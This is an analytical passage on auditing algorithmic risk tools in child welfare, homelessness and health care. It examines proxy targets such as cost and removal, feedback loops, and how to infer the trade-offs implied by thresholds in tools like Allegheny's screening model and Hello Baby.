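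The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost: the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs well, and the patients who will cost most may benefit most from the programme. The rest of the industry also predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and increases spending on primary care and help at home. On that evidence, even a manager who cared only about the budget should have preferred a model that predicted avoidable costs to one that predicted total costs.

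The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Later work has turned the finding into routine checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks reviewers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the same case, looking at the choice of risk factors. It warns that extra information can make a model better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the outcome that matters. In child welfare, the number of vacant foster places in a district might have this effect, because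 it would help predict which children courts remove but has little to do with which children are in danger.

#### A tool that predicted cost on purpose

In Santa Clara County, California, developers deliberately designed the Silicon Valley Triage Tool to predict cost. It ranks homeless people by their chance of being among the most expensive tenth for public services in the coming year. Toros and Flaming built it from the linked records of seven agencies on 57,259 people, and counted the cost of hospitals, ambulances, jail and mental health care (*Prioritizing Homeless Assistance Using Predictive Algorithms*, 2018). The county has far fewer supportive homes, which combine a permanent subsidised tenancy with support services, than people who need them. If 1,000 homes are available, Economic Roundtable (2016), the research group behind the tool, suggests giving them to the 1,000 people most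 likely to keep incurring high costs.

Toros and Flaming argue that housing the most expensive homeless people costs the public less than leaving them homeless. They put the price of supportive housing at $17,000 a year and assumed, from a Los Angeles study, that public costs fall by 68% once someone in the most expensive tenth moves in. A man who costs the public $60,000 a year on the street would then cost $19,200 in services and $17,000 in housing, which leaves $23,800 towards a home for somebody else. Housing a man who costs $8,000 a year could save at most $8,000, which is less than the price of his housing. Toros and Flaming estimated that housing the 1,000 highest scorers would have saved about $19,000 each in 2011, after paying for the homes. They also report that the cost study behind the tool was key evidence for a $950 million housing bond that voters approved in 2016. If so, the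 argument about savings may have helped to house people whom the tool would rank low.

These savings are projected, and the main assumptions behind them come from another county. For the larger group with the top 5% of scores, Toros and Flaming calculated that the savings would disappear if a home cost $29,000 a year or if service costs fell by only 40%.

A model trained to predict cost also favours people the police and hospitals already deal with. An arrest in the previous two years raised the odds of being in the high-cost group by 74%. Women made up 42% of that group but 54% of everyone else. A woman who sleeps in her car and avoids hospitals and the police costs the public almost nothing, so she would rank near the bottom no matter how much danger she was in.

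Toros and Flaming describe the tool as prioritising adults with "the highest needs and public costs", but the target measures only costs. Need and cost do overlap. For example, 14% of the high-cost group had a recent schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with 2% of the others. A county can defend this target if it says openly that savings determine who comes first. If it tells the public that the ranking reflects need, it hides a conflict between meeting need and saving money.

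Other designers have given priority to predicting what happens to the client. Economic Roundtable's *Preventive vs. Remedial Screening Tools* describes later tools designed primarily to find people who will remain homeless, though the triage tools are also meant to identify high public costs. USC Today reports that a research team in Los Angeles cut an intake interview to the 19 questions that best predicted future adverse events for the client and the chance of leaving homelessness for housing.

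### Removal from home

A model trained to predict whether a child will be removed from home predicts what caseworkers and judges will decide. Those decisions are an imperfect guide to maltreatment, as in the hungry boy's case. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the best-known model of this kind.

*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) explains why the developers chose removal from the home as a target. They wanted to estimate long-term risk, to complement the screeners' attention to the immediate allegation. They rejected substantiated maltreatment because it had no very meaningful definition for the less severe reports, mostly of neglect, that make up most of the caseload. They rejected deaths and near-deaths because these were too rare. Removal was frequent enough to model, since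 13% of children in investigated referrals entered foster care within two years, and it showed that workers had been worried enough to take the child away.

The first version contained two models. One predicted removal for children whose referrals the county had investigated, and the other predicted another referral for children it had screened out. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022) describes a later version, which predicts whether a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. Two of these three researchers built the tool, and they call removal "a proxy for serious abuse or neglect".

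The main objection to such a model is that it predicts what the agency will do. The developers raised this concern themselves and tested it using records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Among referred children, 3.14% of those with the top score of 20 had a hospital visit for physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who scored 1. Visits for self-inflicted injuries were about 21 times as common at the top score as at the bottom, while visits for accidental falls, which have less to do with maltreatment, were only 1.4 times as common. These comparisons used the highest score each child ever received, which sometimes came after the injury. When the developers used only scores from the two years before a hospital visit, children treated for assault still had a higher average score (15.0) than those treated for falls (12.0).

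So the score does carry information about real harm, but this does not settle the objection. The health care algorithm would have passed a similar test, because sicker patients generally cost more. Its bias appeared only when researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. The equivalent check in Allegheny would compare injuries among children with the same score, for instance between those whose families had long records with public agencies and those whose families had none.

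In the ethical analysis that the county commissioned, Dare and Gambrill accepted that past contact with child protection might lead the tool to overstate a family's risk. They compared this with predictive policing, where officers stop young Black men more often, find more offences as a result, and so create data that appear to justify more stops. They thought Allegheny's case was different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and an offer of help. The distinction is fair if the closer look corrects the overestimate. But the developers wrote that an investigation can harm a family, and the investigation leaves a record whatever the investigator finds.

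A high score makes an investigation more likely. An investigator who visits the home may find problems that nobody would otherwise have noticed, which makes removal more likely. The county then retrains the model on these cases, and similar families get higher scores, which creates a feedback loop. Allegheny has blocked one part of this loop. Investigators and caseworkers do not see the score, as Rittenhouse and colleagues explain, so it cannot directly influence their decision to seek a removal, though it still influences which families they visit.

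Budget cuts can drive the loop in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 investigated children have similar histories and courts remove 130 of them. The county then loses a quarter of its foster places, and courts remove only 98. A retrained model will put the risk of removal for such a child at just under 10%, down from 13%, although the children are in as much danger as before. If the county investigates only at 12% and above, it will no longer investigate children like these. Fewer investigations lead to fewer removals, and the county appears to need even fewer foster places.

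Many tools rank families instead of applying a fixed percentage cutoff. The ranking would stay the same if removals fell evenly across all groups, but shortages seldom affect every group equally. If foster homes for teenagers are the hardest to find, teenagers will rank lower because fewer of them will be removed.

### Repeat referral

A repeat referral means that someone contacted the hotline about the same child again. The Allegheny developers used it as the outcome to predict for screened-out children because a child who was rightly screened out should not soon need another call. Of the screened-out children, 53% were referred again within two years.

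This target depends on who sees the child and how readily they report. A boy whose teacher, doctor and probation officer all have a duty to report will get more referrals than a toddler who sees nobody outside the family. A neighbour with a grudge can also add referrals. The developers noted that the absence of a new call "does not mean that the child is truly safe".

The agency's budget affects the target through the hotline, because an unanswered call never becomes a referral. In late 2014, Pennsylvania required more people to report suspected abuse and changed its definition of maltreatment. Calls increased, and the press reported that the state hotline had too few staff to handle them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that the repeat-referral model performed worse on referrals from early 2014, whose follow-up period ran into the new rules. Given one screened-out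 child who was referred again and one who was not, the model gave the first child the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 73% across all years. The removal model showed no similar drop. The developers suggested that the late-2014 changes explained the repeat-referral model's drop but called this speculative, and the 2014 sample was small. Still, the episode shows how a change in reporting rules can weaken a model even if families behave as before.

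### Injury or death

Serious injury and death come closest to the harm that agencies exist to prevent, but they are rare, which makes them hard to use as training targets. Over nearly five years, the Allegheny developers found only 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral. Screeners had screened out 10 of them. No one can train a reliable model on 21 cases, and Saxena and colleagues warn that regression models generally perform poorly on extreme cases such as severe abuse. Several counties could pool their records to get more cases.

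Hospital injuries are more common than deaths, but they leave out most neglect and emotional abuse and depend on a doctor recognising what happened. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from more than twenty years ago in which doctors were more likely to miss abusive head injuries in white children than in minority children.

The agency's budget influences injury records the least because hospitals, not caseworkers, make them. It still has some influence, since a family that gets good help may avoid an injury and then look low-risk in the records. If the county cut that help, injuries would rise and a retrained model would give similar families higher scores. The reverse happens with removals, which makes injury a useful check on a model even where it is too rare to be the target. Researchers have also used injuries to measure whether screening tools make children safer.

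### Families that nobody investigated

All these targets share a further problem, which is that the county sees only what followed the decision it made on each referral. When it investigates, it never learns how the child would have fared otherwise, and when it screens out the call, nobody visits to check on the child. The Allegheny developers observed that an ideal dataset would follow children after a referral with no intervention at all, and that child protection never has such data. Hospital researchers can come closer because they can study patients who went home without any follow-up service.

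A model trained only on investigated families can be badly wrong about the rest. Suppose a county receives 200 calls about families with no previous record. Screeners investigate the 20 most alarming calls, and courts remove children in 6 of those cases. The model has no data on how alarming a caller sounded, so it estimates a 30% chance of removal for all families without a record, including the other 180, whose real risk may be 3%. The model can also underestimate risk if screeners dismiss calls about dangerous families, because those families never enter the training data.

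Allegheny County used to require a visit, called a field screen, before staff could screen out a general report involving a child aged six or younger. These visits gave some evidence of what screeners miss when they don't see the family. In research quoted by Dare and Gambrill, screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children than white children when a visit was required, and more inclined to screen Black children in when it was not. Seeing the family seems to have corrected some of the suspicion screeners formed from paperwork, although the children in the two situations also differed in age. When the county introduced the tool, it limited automatic visits to children aged three and under and a few other categories, and so lost some of this evidence.

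An agency can recover part of the missing information from hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated them. If calls go to whichever screener is free, researchers can also compare strict and lenient screeners, because the extra families a strict screener sends for investigation show what a lenient one leaves out. The agency could also visit a random sample of screened-out families and offer help. This would give the clearest answer, but it would intrude on families against whom there is little evidence, so it needs ethical approval first.

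### The target-swap test

Auditors can use the health care study's experiment with three targets as a general audit. They need the agency's historical records but not the supplier's code, because the experiment tests the choice of target.

1. List the recorded outcomes that could reasonably stand for the system's stated goal. Include at least one that the agency's own staff do not decide, such as hospital treatment for an injury.
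2. Train one model for each outcome, using the same people, the same inputs and the same method. Keep about a third of the records out of the training.
3. Rank the people in the held-back records with each model, and take as many from the top as the service has places. Note how much of every outcome each top group accounts for.
4. Read the files of the people who are in one top group and not in another. Experienced caseworkers should do this without knowing which model selected whom.

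Checking a small sample of the data may be enough to reveal a problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as prediction targets using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

Suppose a county has 100 places in a new programme of home visits for older people, and 1,000 people who might use it. The auditor trains one model to predict what the county will spend on each person next year, and another to predict serious harm, defined here as a hospital stay for a fracture, malnutrition or an untreated infection. Of the 1,000 people, 120 later suffer such harm.

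| Selected by | People | Later seriously harmed | Average county spending next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 55 | 22 | $30,000 |
| Cost model only | 45 | 5 | $34,000 |
| Harm model only | 45 | 18 | $6,000 |
| Neither model | 855 | 75 | $5,300 |

The cost model's top 100 includes 27 of the people who later suffered serious harm, and the harm model's includes 40. Predicting harm instead of cost would therefore bring the programme to 13 more of these people. However, the harm model's group accounts for about $1.9 million of next year's spending, compared with about $3.2 million for the cost model's group, so a manager would have less spending to try to reduce.

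The files show why the two models select different people. One man selected only by the cost model has had round-the-clock care since a stroke. His care is expensive, but he is safe because someone is always with him. An 84-year-old widow selected only by the harm model has fallen twice and never asked the county for anything. The man's low risk is no reason to cut his care, which is probably what keeps the risk low, but it does suggest that the new home visits would help the widow more than him.

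If the top groups had been nearly identical, the choice of target would have made little difference. The auditor should trust such a result only if at least one target came from outside the agency, since removals and repeat referrals can agree simply because both reflect the same reports. Here the groups differ substantially, so the county has to choose a target. It could train the model on a combination of harm and cost, as the health care researchers did with the manufacturer, but someone would still have to decide how many dollars of spending should count the same as one broken hip.

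## Working out the trade-off behind a threshold

Once an agency has chosen what its model predicts, it still has to decide how high a score must be before staff act. Anyone who knows the risk at that threshold can calculate the trade-off it implies.

### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a child has a probability *p* of suffering serious harm, and that acting would certainly prevent it. If the agency acts, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the child would have been safe anyway and the family has gone through a needless intervention. Let C_FP be the cost of this false positive. If the agency does nothing, there is a probability of *p* that the child comes to harm. Let C_FN be the cost of this false negative.

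Expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Expected cost of doing nothing = *p* × C_FN

The agency should act when doing nothing has the higher expected cost, which means when *p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives *p* × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and so:

Act when *p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a needless intervention, so the two can be measured in any shared unit. If officials think a missed case is nine times as bad, they should act at any risk above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

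An auditor usually knows the threshold and wants the ratio. Exactly at the threshold the two expected costs are equal, which gives the implied trade-off:

C_FN ÷ C_FP = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

| Risk at the threshold | Needless interventions that one missed case must outweigh |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

Medical researchers use the same rule in decision curve analysis. If a man would have a biopsy for prostate cancer at a risk of 20% but not below it, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* derives the 20% from the ratio of four. Patients and doctors can have different thresholds, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome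 risk prediction models* points out, and a patient can usually insist on his own. A family reported to a hotline cannot, because the agency sets one threshold for everybody.

The *p* in these formulas has to be a probability, and many risk scores are not probabilities. The hungry boy's score of 68 out of 100 doesn't mean he has a 68% chance of removal. To find the risk at the county's threshold of 75, an auditor would count how many children who scored about 75 in the past were later removed by courts. If 12 in 100 were removed, the risk at the threshold is 12% and the implied ratio is about 7.

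### When help works only some of the time

The first formula assumes that acting always prevents the harm. Most services prevent some of it, and they cost the same whether or not the family turns out to need them. Let *c* be the cost of serving one family, *e* the share of harm that the service prevents, and *V* the value of avoiding one harm. Serving a family with risk *p* prevents *p* × *e* harms on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *V* is greater than *c*. At the threshold the two are equal:

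*V* = *c* ÷ (*p* × *e*)

This is the earlier break-even calculation for prevention, except that it puts a value on the harm itself and not just on what the state would spend on foster care.

An agency might offer a home-visiting programme, at $9,500 per family, to those with at least a 10% risk of harm. If the visits prevent half of cases, the agency pays $190,000 for each case prevented among families at the threshold. That rises to $475,000 if they prevent a fifth and $1.9 million if they prevent a twentieth. A high figure may therefore mean that the agency puts great weight on children's safety or that its service is weak.

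The value of *e* is often disputed. Cohen (2025), in *home visiting more hype than hope*, writes that the latest federal study of four popular American home-visiting programmes found negligible effects after five to seven years. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *New HHS Study Finds Home Visiting Services Improve Family Wellbeing* (2025) describes the findings as statistically significant, long-term benefits for mothers and families. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a large study can detect an effect too small to matter much to a family. But *e* is the size of the effect, so an auditor cannot fill in the formula from statistical significance alone.

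### The Hello Baby model

Allegheny County has published enough about its Hello Baby programme for an outsider to try these calculations. The programme began in September 2020 and offers voluntary help to families with newborns. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023) says an analysis of child deaths was part of the reason for it. The county's separate hotline tool scores calls, so it cannot help a child nobody has called about. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) reports that nobody had called the hotline beforehand in more than half of the cases where a child died or nearly died from maltreatment.

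Every family can use the programme's website and helpline. The county offers the families with the highest predicted risk a place in the Priority tier. There, a social worker and a family engagement specialist help with whatever the family needs, such as nappies, transport, a threatened eviction or drug treatment, until the child turns three. The Family Support tier, one level below, is run through neighbourhood centres. Mothers can opt out of the scoring, and families can refuse the help.

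*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict whether, before a child's third birthday, child protection would remove the child from home because of maltreatment. The developers used records of 52,520 births between 2012 and 2015, set aside 13,155 for testing, and kept siblings together so that no family appeared in both the training and test data. According to the 2020 report, they also tried referrals, opened cases and removals for physical abuse as targets. They chose removal of any kind partly because it best separated high-risk from low-risk children, and partly because it requires a court's involvement.

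The Priority tier covered the top 5% of scores, or about 658 births in the test group. Of those children, 19.9%, or about 131, were later in foster care, and they made up 54% of all removals in the group. The group therefore had about 242 removals in total, roughly 110 of them among children below the threshold. About four children above the threshold were not removed for every one who was.

The paper's abstract and table of results swap two labels, giving "recall" as 19.93% and "precision" as 54.10%. Recall, the share of all removals that the selected group accounts for, is 54%, and precision, the share of the selected group later removed, is about 20%. If the paper's labels were right, 54% of the 658 selected children would have been removed, and they would make up only a fifth of all removals. About 1,790 of the 13,155 children, or nearly 14%, would then have entered foster care, but the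 true rate was 1.8%. The 2020 report labels the figures correctly.

Vaithianathan and colleagues also checked the scores against deaths and near-deaths, which the model was not trained to predict. Children in the top 5% were 5.54 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment (95% confidence interval 3.41 to 9.00). The relative risk was about 2.8 for a similar number of families picked at random from those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and about 3.3 for teenage mothers. So the model identifies children in danger better than those simple rules do.

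A threshold at the top 5% still misses most such deaths and near-deaths. There were 93 among the 52,520 births, and the rates in the 2020 report put about 21 of them in the top 5% and the other 72 or so below the threshold. The top group's relative risk of 5.54 is high, but the group is so small that most of the deaths and near-deaths still happen in the other 95% of families.

### Finding the risk at the line

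The formula uses the risk of the lowest-risk family above the line. The 19.9% is the average risk of everybody above the line, so it would be a mistake to put it into the formula and conclude that the county treats a missed case as four times as bad as a needless offer of help.

Suppose a programme has 100 places and gives 50 to families with a 32% risk and 50 to families with an 8% risk, so the average risk is 20%. If the programme loses one place, the agency has to justify excluding a family with an 8% risk. The average risk gives a trade-off ratio of 4, while the 8% risk at the threshold gives 11.5.

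The published results for Hello Baby's tiers allow only a rough estimate of the risk at the line:

| Tier | Births in the test group | Removed by age three | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 662 | 20.0% | 54.1% |
| Family Support | 3,204 | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Universal services only | 9,289 | less than 0.1% | 3.3% |

If risk rises steadily with the score, the risk at the bottom of the Priority tier is between 3.2% and 20%. The implied ratio is then between 4 and about 30, which is too wide a range to settle whether the threshold is in the right place.

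The county could narrow this range by counting removals among families just above and just below the line. Chance would still matter, because a band one percentage point wide contains only about 132 of the test births. If courts removed 11 of those children, the observed rate would be about 8%, but the true risk could plausibly be between 5% and 14%. The implied ratio would be 19 at a risk of 5% and about 6 at a risk of 14%. Adding later years of births would help if the analysts accounted for the families who had received the programme by then.

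The answer also depends on which harm the agency means to prevent. The average rate of death or near-death was 8 per 1,000 in the Priority tier and 3.8 per 1,000 in the tier below. For that harm, the same threshold implies that one missed case outweighs between 124 and 262 needless offers. Neither set of numbers is the county's "real" ratio, so an auditor has to name the harm before quoting one.

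A single threshold can also imply different trade-offs for different groups. In the Priority tier, the removal rate was 24.8% for white children and 16.0% for non-white children. If the risks at the threshold differ in the same direction, the county offers help to non-white families at a lower risk of removal, and so implicitly gives more weight to a missed case among them. The 2020 report describes this as an exception to a generally even pattern, since 40.4% of the white families and 38.2% of the non-white families later had at least one of several other recorded problems, such as homelessness or a mother's time in jail. The difference favors non-white families when the county is offering help, but it would be harder to defend if the county used the same threshold to decide whom to investigate.

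Once someone has settled on a ratio, decision curve analysis can show whether the model is worth using at all. It calculates a net benefit:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of people scored and *p* is the risk at the threshold. If the risk at Hello Baby's line were 8%, each needless offer would count as 0.087 of a missed case. Subtracting the 527 false positives at that rate from the 131 true positives leaves about 85, or 6.5 per 1,000 births. Offering a Priority place to every family would score far below zero, because nearly 13,000 needless offers would outweigh the 242 good ones. Results at several thresholds are more useful than results at one, because readers who weigh the errors differently can find a threshold that suits them. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography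 Referral*, a study of heart patients, reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%.

To put a dollar value on avoiding a removal, the county would also need *e*. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in *Hello Baby*, compared children born since the programme began with those born earlier. They found fewer investigations, and fewer substantiated ones, but no clear change in foster care placements, the outcome closest to the one the model predicts. As long as *e* for placements could be zero, the formula has no upper limit, and nobody can say what the county is paying to prevent a placement. The 2025 paper estimates that choosing families with the model could make intensive services seven times as cost-effective as choosing them by poverty, but only if those services work for families at such high risk.

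### A budget cut that changes the ratio

The figures in this example are invented. A county runs a home-visiting programme for newborns that costs $9,500 per family and prevents half of the serious harm that would otherwise occur. It has 600 places, which go to the families ranked highest for risk. The last family to get a place has a risk of 8%. The county council then halves the budget. The programme manager keeps the same model and ranking but fills only 300 places, and the last family to get one now has a risk of 18%.

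| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 600 | 300 |
| Risk at the line | 8% | 18% |
| Needless interventions that one missed case must outweigh | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| Implied value of avoiding one harm | $237,500 | about $106,000 |

The county's current threshold implies that it gives a missed child less than half the weight it did a year ago, but nobody decided that missed children matter less. The councillors voted for a smaller budget, the manager set the threshold to match the places she had left, and the software supplier entered the new cutoff.

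The 300 families who lost their places had risks between 8% and 18%. If the average was 12%, about 36 of their children will come to serious harm, and the visits would have prevented 18 of those cases. The council saved $2.85 million, or about $158,000 for each case it could have prevented. It may have had good reasons, such as keeping a women's refuge open. But the budget papers show the saving and the software settings show the new cutoff, and neither will show the 18 preventable cases unless somebody does this calculation. This is a hidden objective conflict, although every step that led to it was public.

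The threshold can also rise without a cut, if more people need the same number of places. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) estimates that federal reductions in food and medical benefits could increase neglect-related referrals by 20–30% within a year. The estimate appears in a request for more funding, so the department had a reason not to underestimate. If the figure is roughly right and the number of investigators stays the same, any county in this position will have to investigate a smaller share of its calls, and a threshold based on capacity will rise automatically.

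### What a capacity threshold reveals

In the invented county, the ratio fell because the budget was cut. A manager who sets the threshold at 18% may believe strongly that families at 8% deserve help too. Her threshold shows what she could afford, so it would be unfair to infer her values from it.

An auditor can find out whether capacity or judgement sets the threshold by asking what staff would do with 50 more places. If they would lower the threshold to fill them, capacity sets it. If they would leave some empty because the next families don't need the service, the threshold reflects a view about need. Old records can also show whether the threshold moved when staffing changed. The councillors who set the budget do make a choice, but they weigh children's services against roads, libraries and taxes, so even their decision isn't a pure measure of how much they value a child's safety.

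Hello Baby's threshold seems to have been based on both capacity and need. In Allegheny County's *Childrens Bureau grant application* (2020), officials defined the Priority group as "five percent of all births" and set a target of 350 families. With about 13,000 births a year, 5% is about 650 families. The county may have expected many of them to decline, which would explain the gap. The 2020 report says that intensive services have "limited service slots due to their associated cost". It also says the county has an ethical obligation to put the children with the most risks first and a "fiscal imperative" to get the most benefit for the money. It does not derive the 5% by weighing the children who would be missed against the offers made to families who did not need them.

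The model sorts births into 20 equal bands, and at first only families in band 20 qualified for the Priority tier. According to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, which retells a profile from Administration for Children and Families' *Child Welfare Community Collaborations Cohort 2 Grantee Profiles* (2024), the county later found that families in bands 19 and 20 had similar characteristics and admitted both. This doubled the eligible share of births to 10%. The stated reason was need, but the county had also increased its capacity by adding a second provider in 2022. Lysy notes that a cut in child welfare funding could affect plans to expand. If the county ever returns to band 20 alone, the reason could be a smaller budget rather than a change in the families in band 19.

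#### Separating money from intrusion

The cost of a needless intervention has two parts. One is what the agency spends, and the other is what the family goes through. An agency that adds them together can present a shortage of staff as concern for privacy. If *h* is the harm of the intrusion to one family, in the same units as the other costs, the formula becomes:

*V* = (*c* + *h*) ÷ (*p* × *e*)

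Few people will enjoy putting a dollar figure on a frightened family, but leaving *h* out amounts to setting it at zero. Suppose a county values avoiding one serious harm at $150,000. An investigation costs $1,500 in staff time, prevents half the harm, and does harm to the family that officials put at $6,000. These numbers are also invented. They give the county two thresholds to compare with the one it uses:

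- If staff time were free, the county should investigate at any risk above 8%, which is $6,000 ÷ (0.5 × $150,000). Below that level, the investigation does more harm than good, and leaving the family alone serves the protective goal.
- With staff time included, the figure is 10%.
- The county has only enough investigators to reach families at 18% or more.

The county's own figures justify investigating families between 10% and 18%, and a shortage of staff is the only reason it doesn't. Officials therefore can't defend the high threshold in this range as a way of sparing families. For families between 8% and 10%, they could say openly that the benefit is too small to justify the cost. The system's designers have to decide whether to close the gap by paying for more places or by improving the predictions.

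The size of *h* depends heavily on what happens to families who score above the threshold. For Hello Baby it is probably small, since a family can say no. Vaithianathan and colleagues think a needless offer is unlikely to harm a family, and worry mainly that it takes a place from a child with greater needs. But the programme's workers must by law report suspected abuse, so accepting help also means letting in someone who may have to call the hotline. The 2020 report describes this effect as very small, if it exists. For the county's hotline tool, which has a mandatory band of high scores, *h* is much larger, so a threshold that suits one tool would not suit the other.

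### Inferring values from who gets help

The formulas so far assume that a service does the same proportion of good for everyone. If it does more for some people, an agency may put them first because they benefit more or because it cares more about them, and the ranking looks the same either way. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a way to distinguish these two reasons.

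In an invented example, a county gives places in a programme to families with a parent in addiction treatment before families with a disabled parent. For every 100 families served, the programme prevents 10 harms in the first group and 20 in the second. The county could justify this order only by treating a harm in the first group as at least twice as bad as a harm in the second. If these figures were reversed, the same order would be consistent with caring about both groups equally, or even with caring somewhat less about the first.

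Björkegren and colleagues extend this to many characteristics and several outcomes at once. In their model, the value of serving a household is:

Value = *w* × (*b*₁ × effect on outcome 1 + *b*₂ × effect on outcome 2 + … + *a*)

*w* is the weight the policy gives to that kind of household, each *b* is the value it places on one outcome, and *a* is any value it places on serving the household whatever the measured effects. The researchers first estimate how much each household gains, preferably from a randomised trial. They then search for the weights that make the actual ranking most likely, allowing for some error. The method also works when they know only which households were served, but the estimates are less precise.

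The researchers tested the method on PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme, using its effects on consumption, child health and school attendance. Indigenous households were more likely to get the programme, but they also gained much more from it. After accounting for those larger gains, the researchers found that the policy gave indigenous households no extra weight, and possibly less than others. It did give extra weight to poorer, larger and less educated households, much as Mexican residents did when the researchers surveyed them in 2023. Which households should come first also depended heavily on the outcome. An official who cared only about schooling should have put richer households first, while one who cared only about consumption should have put indigenous households first.

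To use the method in social care, an auditor would need good evidence on who benefits, which agencies seldom have. In its grant application, Allegheny promised a randomised trial of the Priority tier, which would have provided some of this evidence. The evaluation by Huhr and colleagues instead compares the county with its own past, so it provides little evidence about which families gained most.

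The full method also needs at least one characteristic that affects how much people gain but isn't a reason to value those people more. Distance from a clinic might qualify, if home visits help remote families most. Officials have to agree on which characteristics qualify, and some will be contentious.

Differences in cost are a further difficulty. Björkegren and colleagues assume that every household costs the same to serve, which is reasonable for a standard programme. In adult social care, however, one person may need $5,000 of help a year and another $80,000. If an auditor ignored this difference, a council that turned down the person who needed $80,000 to help sixteen others would appear to place little value on people with severe disabilities. That might be true, but the allocation alone wouldn't prove it. The auditor would have to compare the gain per dollar, and then ask whether the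 council meant to ration care that way.

### Measuring a threshold that staff set by judgement

Staff at many hotlines have no predictive score but still apply a threshold when they decide which calls to investigate. Screening threshold analysis measures where that threshold falls. Analysts take every report from a given period and note whether staff screened it in. They then check whether the agency confirmed maltreatment within a set time, and sort the reports into correct decisions, missed cases and needless investigations.

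Kearney, Hollinshead and colleagues (2022), in *Child Welfare Triage*, applied the method to reports from July 2016 to June 2018, with a 180-day follow-up. The journal version is *Child welfare triage* (Kearney, Wilson and colleagues, 2023). The agency was Indiana's, according to the Morgridge Family Foundation's *New research enables better decision making in child welfare*, and several of the researchers worked for it.

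Intake staff screened in 92.87% of reports. They caught 94.6% of those in which the agency confirmed maltreatment, but screened out only 8.5% of those in which it did not. Screening in the same share of reports at random would have caught about 93% of the confirmed cases and screened out about 7% of the rest, so the staff's decisions were only slightly better than chance. Kearney and colleagues describe the intake system as risk averse and suggest that it may be spending money on investigations that could have gone towards helping families.

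A threshold that is too low can serve both goals badly. Indiana was paying for a great many investigations, and each needless one also burdened a family. A higher threshold might have saved money and spared families, but only if staff could tell which reports did not need investigating, and these results give little reason to think they could.

The method can also estimate the risk at the line, which the implied ratio depends on. Suppose a county screens in 600 of 1,000 calls one year and 700 of 1,000 similar calls the next. If the extra 100 investigations confirm eight cases, the risk at the line is about 8% and the implied ratio is 11.5. The Indiana study made a related comparison between counties. Counties that screened in more reports had higher false positive rates and lower false negative rates, and the link with false positives was slightly stronger.

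The count of missed cases is the least reliable of these figures because, as with repeat referrals in Allegheny, the agency usually learns what happened to a screened-out child only if somebody reports the family again. For a case to count here, an investigator must also confirm the maltreatment within the 180 days. The true risk among screened-out calls is therefore probably higher than the analysis suggests, and an agency that raised its threshold based on such figures alone could miss more children than it expected.

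## Checking how a score becomes a decision

Two counties can buy the same model, set the same threshold and still investigate different families. They might differ on whether the threshold applies to the child named in the call or to the highest-scoring child in the household, and on whether a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override the result. An agency can change these rules without changing the model, so the accuracy figures in the developers' report may not apply to the system the agency actually uses.

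### How Allegheny turns scores into actions

Allegheny's hotline tool estimates each child's chance of removal from home within two years and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The score is a rank, not a probability. The developers sorted children from old referrals by estimated risk and divided them into 20 equal groups, so a child who scores 20 has an estimate that would have put them in the riskiest 5% of those earlier children. Courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20, so even the highest score does not mean that removal is nearly certain.

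*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains that the county attaches a default decision to some scores. These defaults apply only to calls about less severe neglect, because state law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse and severe neglect whatever the score.

| Band | Families in it | Default decision |
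|---|---|---|
| High risk | Someone in the household scores 18 or higher, and at least one child on the referral is under 16 | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides |
| Low risk | Every score is 12 or lower, and every child is at least seven | Screen out, as a recommendation |
| No band | All other families | None, so the call screener decides |

A screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop a high-risk case, but the default for a low-risk case is only a recommendation. The county therefore guards more against missed cases than against needless investigations. This preference may be sensible, but an auditor who calculated the trade-off from the threshold alone would miss it.

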